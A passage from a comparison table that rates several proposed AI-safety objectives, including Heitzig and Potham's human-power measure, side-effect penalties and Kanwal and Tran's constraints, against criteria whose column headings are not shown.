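| Heitzig and Potham's human power | Only if habit stops people acting on their wants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless enough others gain |
| Side-effect penalties | No | Only if the AI loses it too | No | Depends on the version | No |
| Kanwal and Tran's constraints | Yes, if measured person by person | Mainly when preferences are uncertain | Not specified | Depends on the baseline | Not worked out |
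| Check on the effective number | Yes | Only if the person was using it | Yes | Yes, if the person approves | No |
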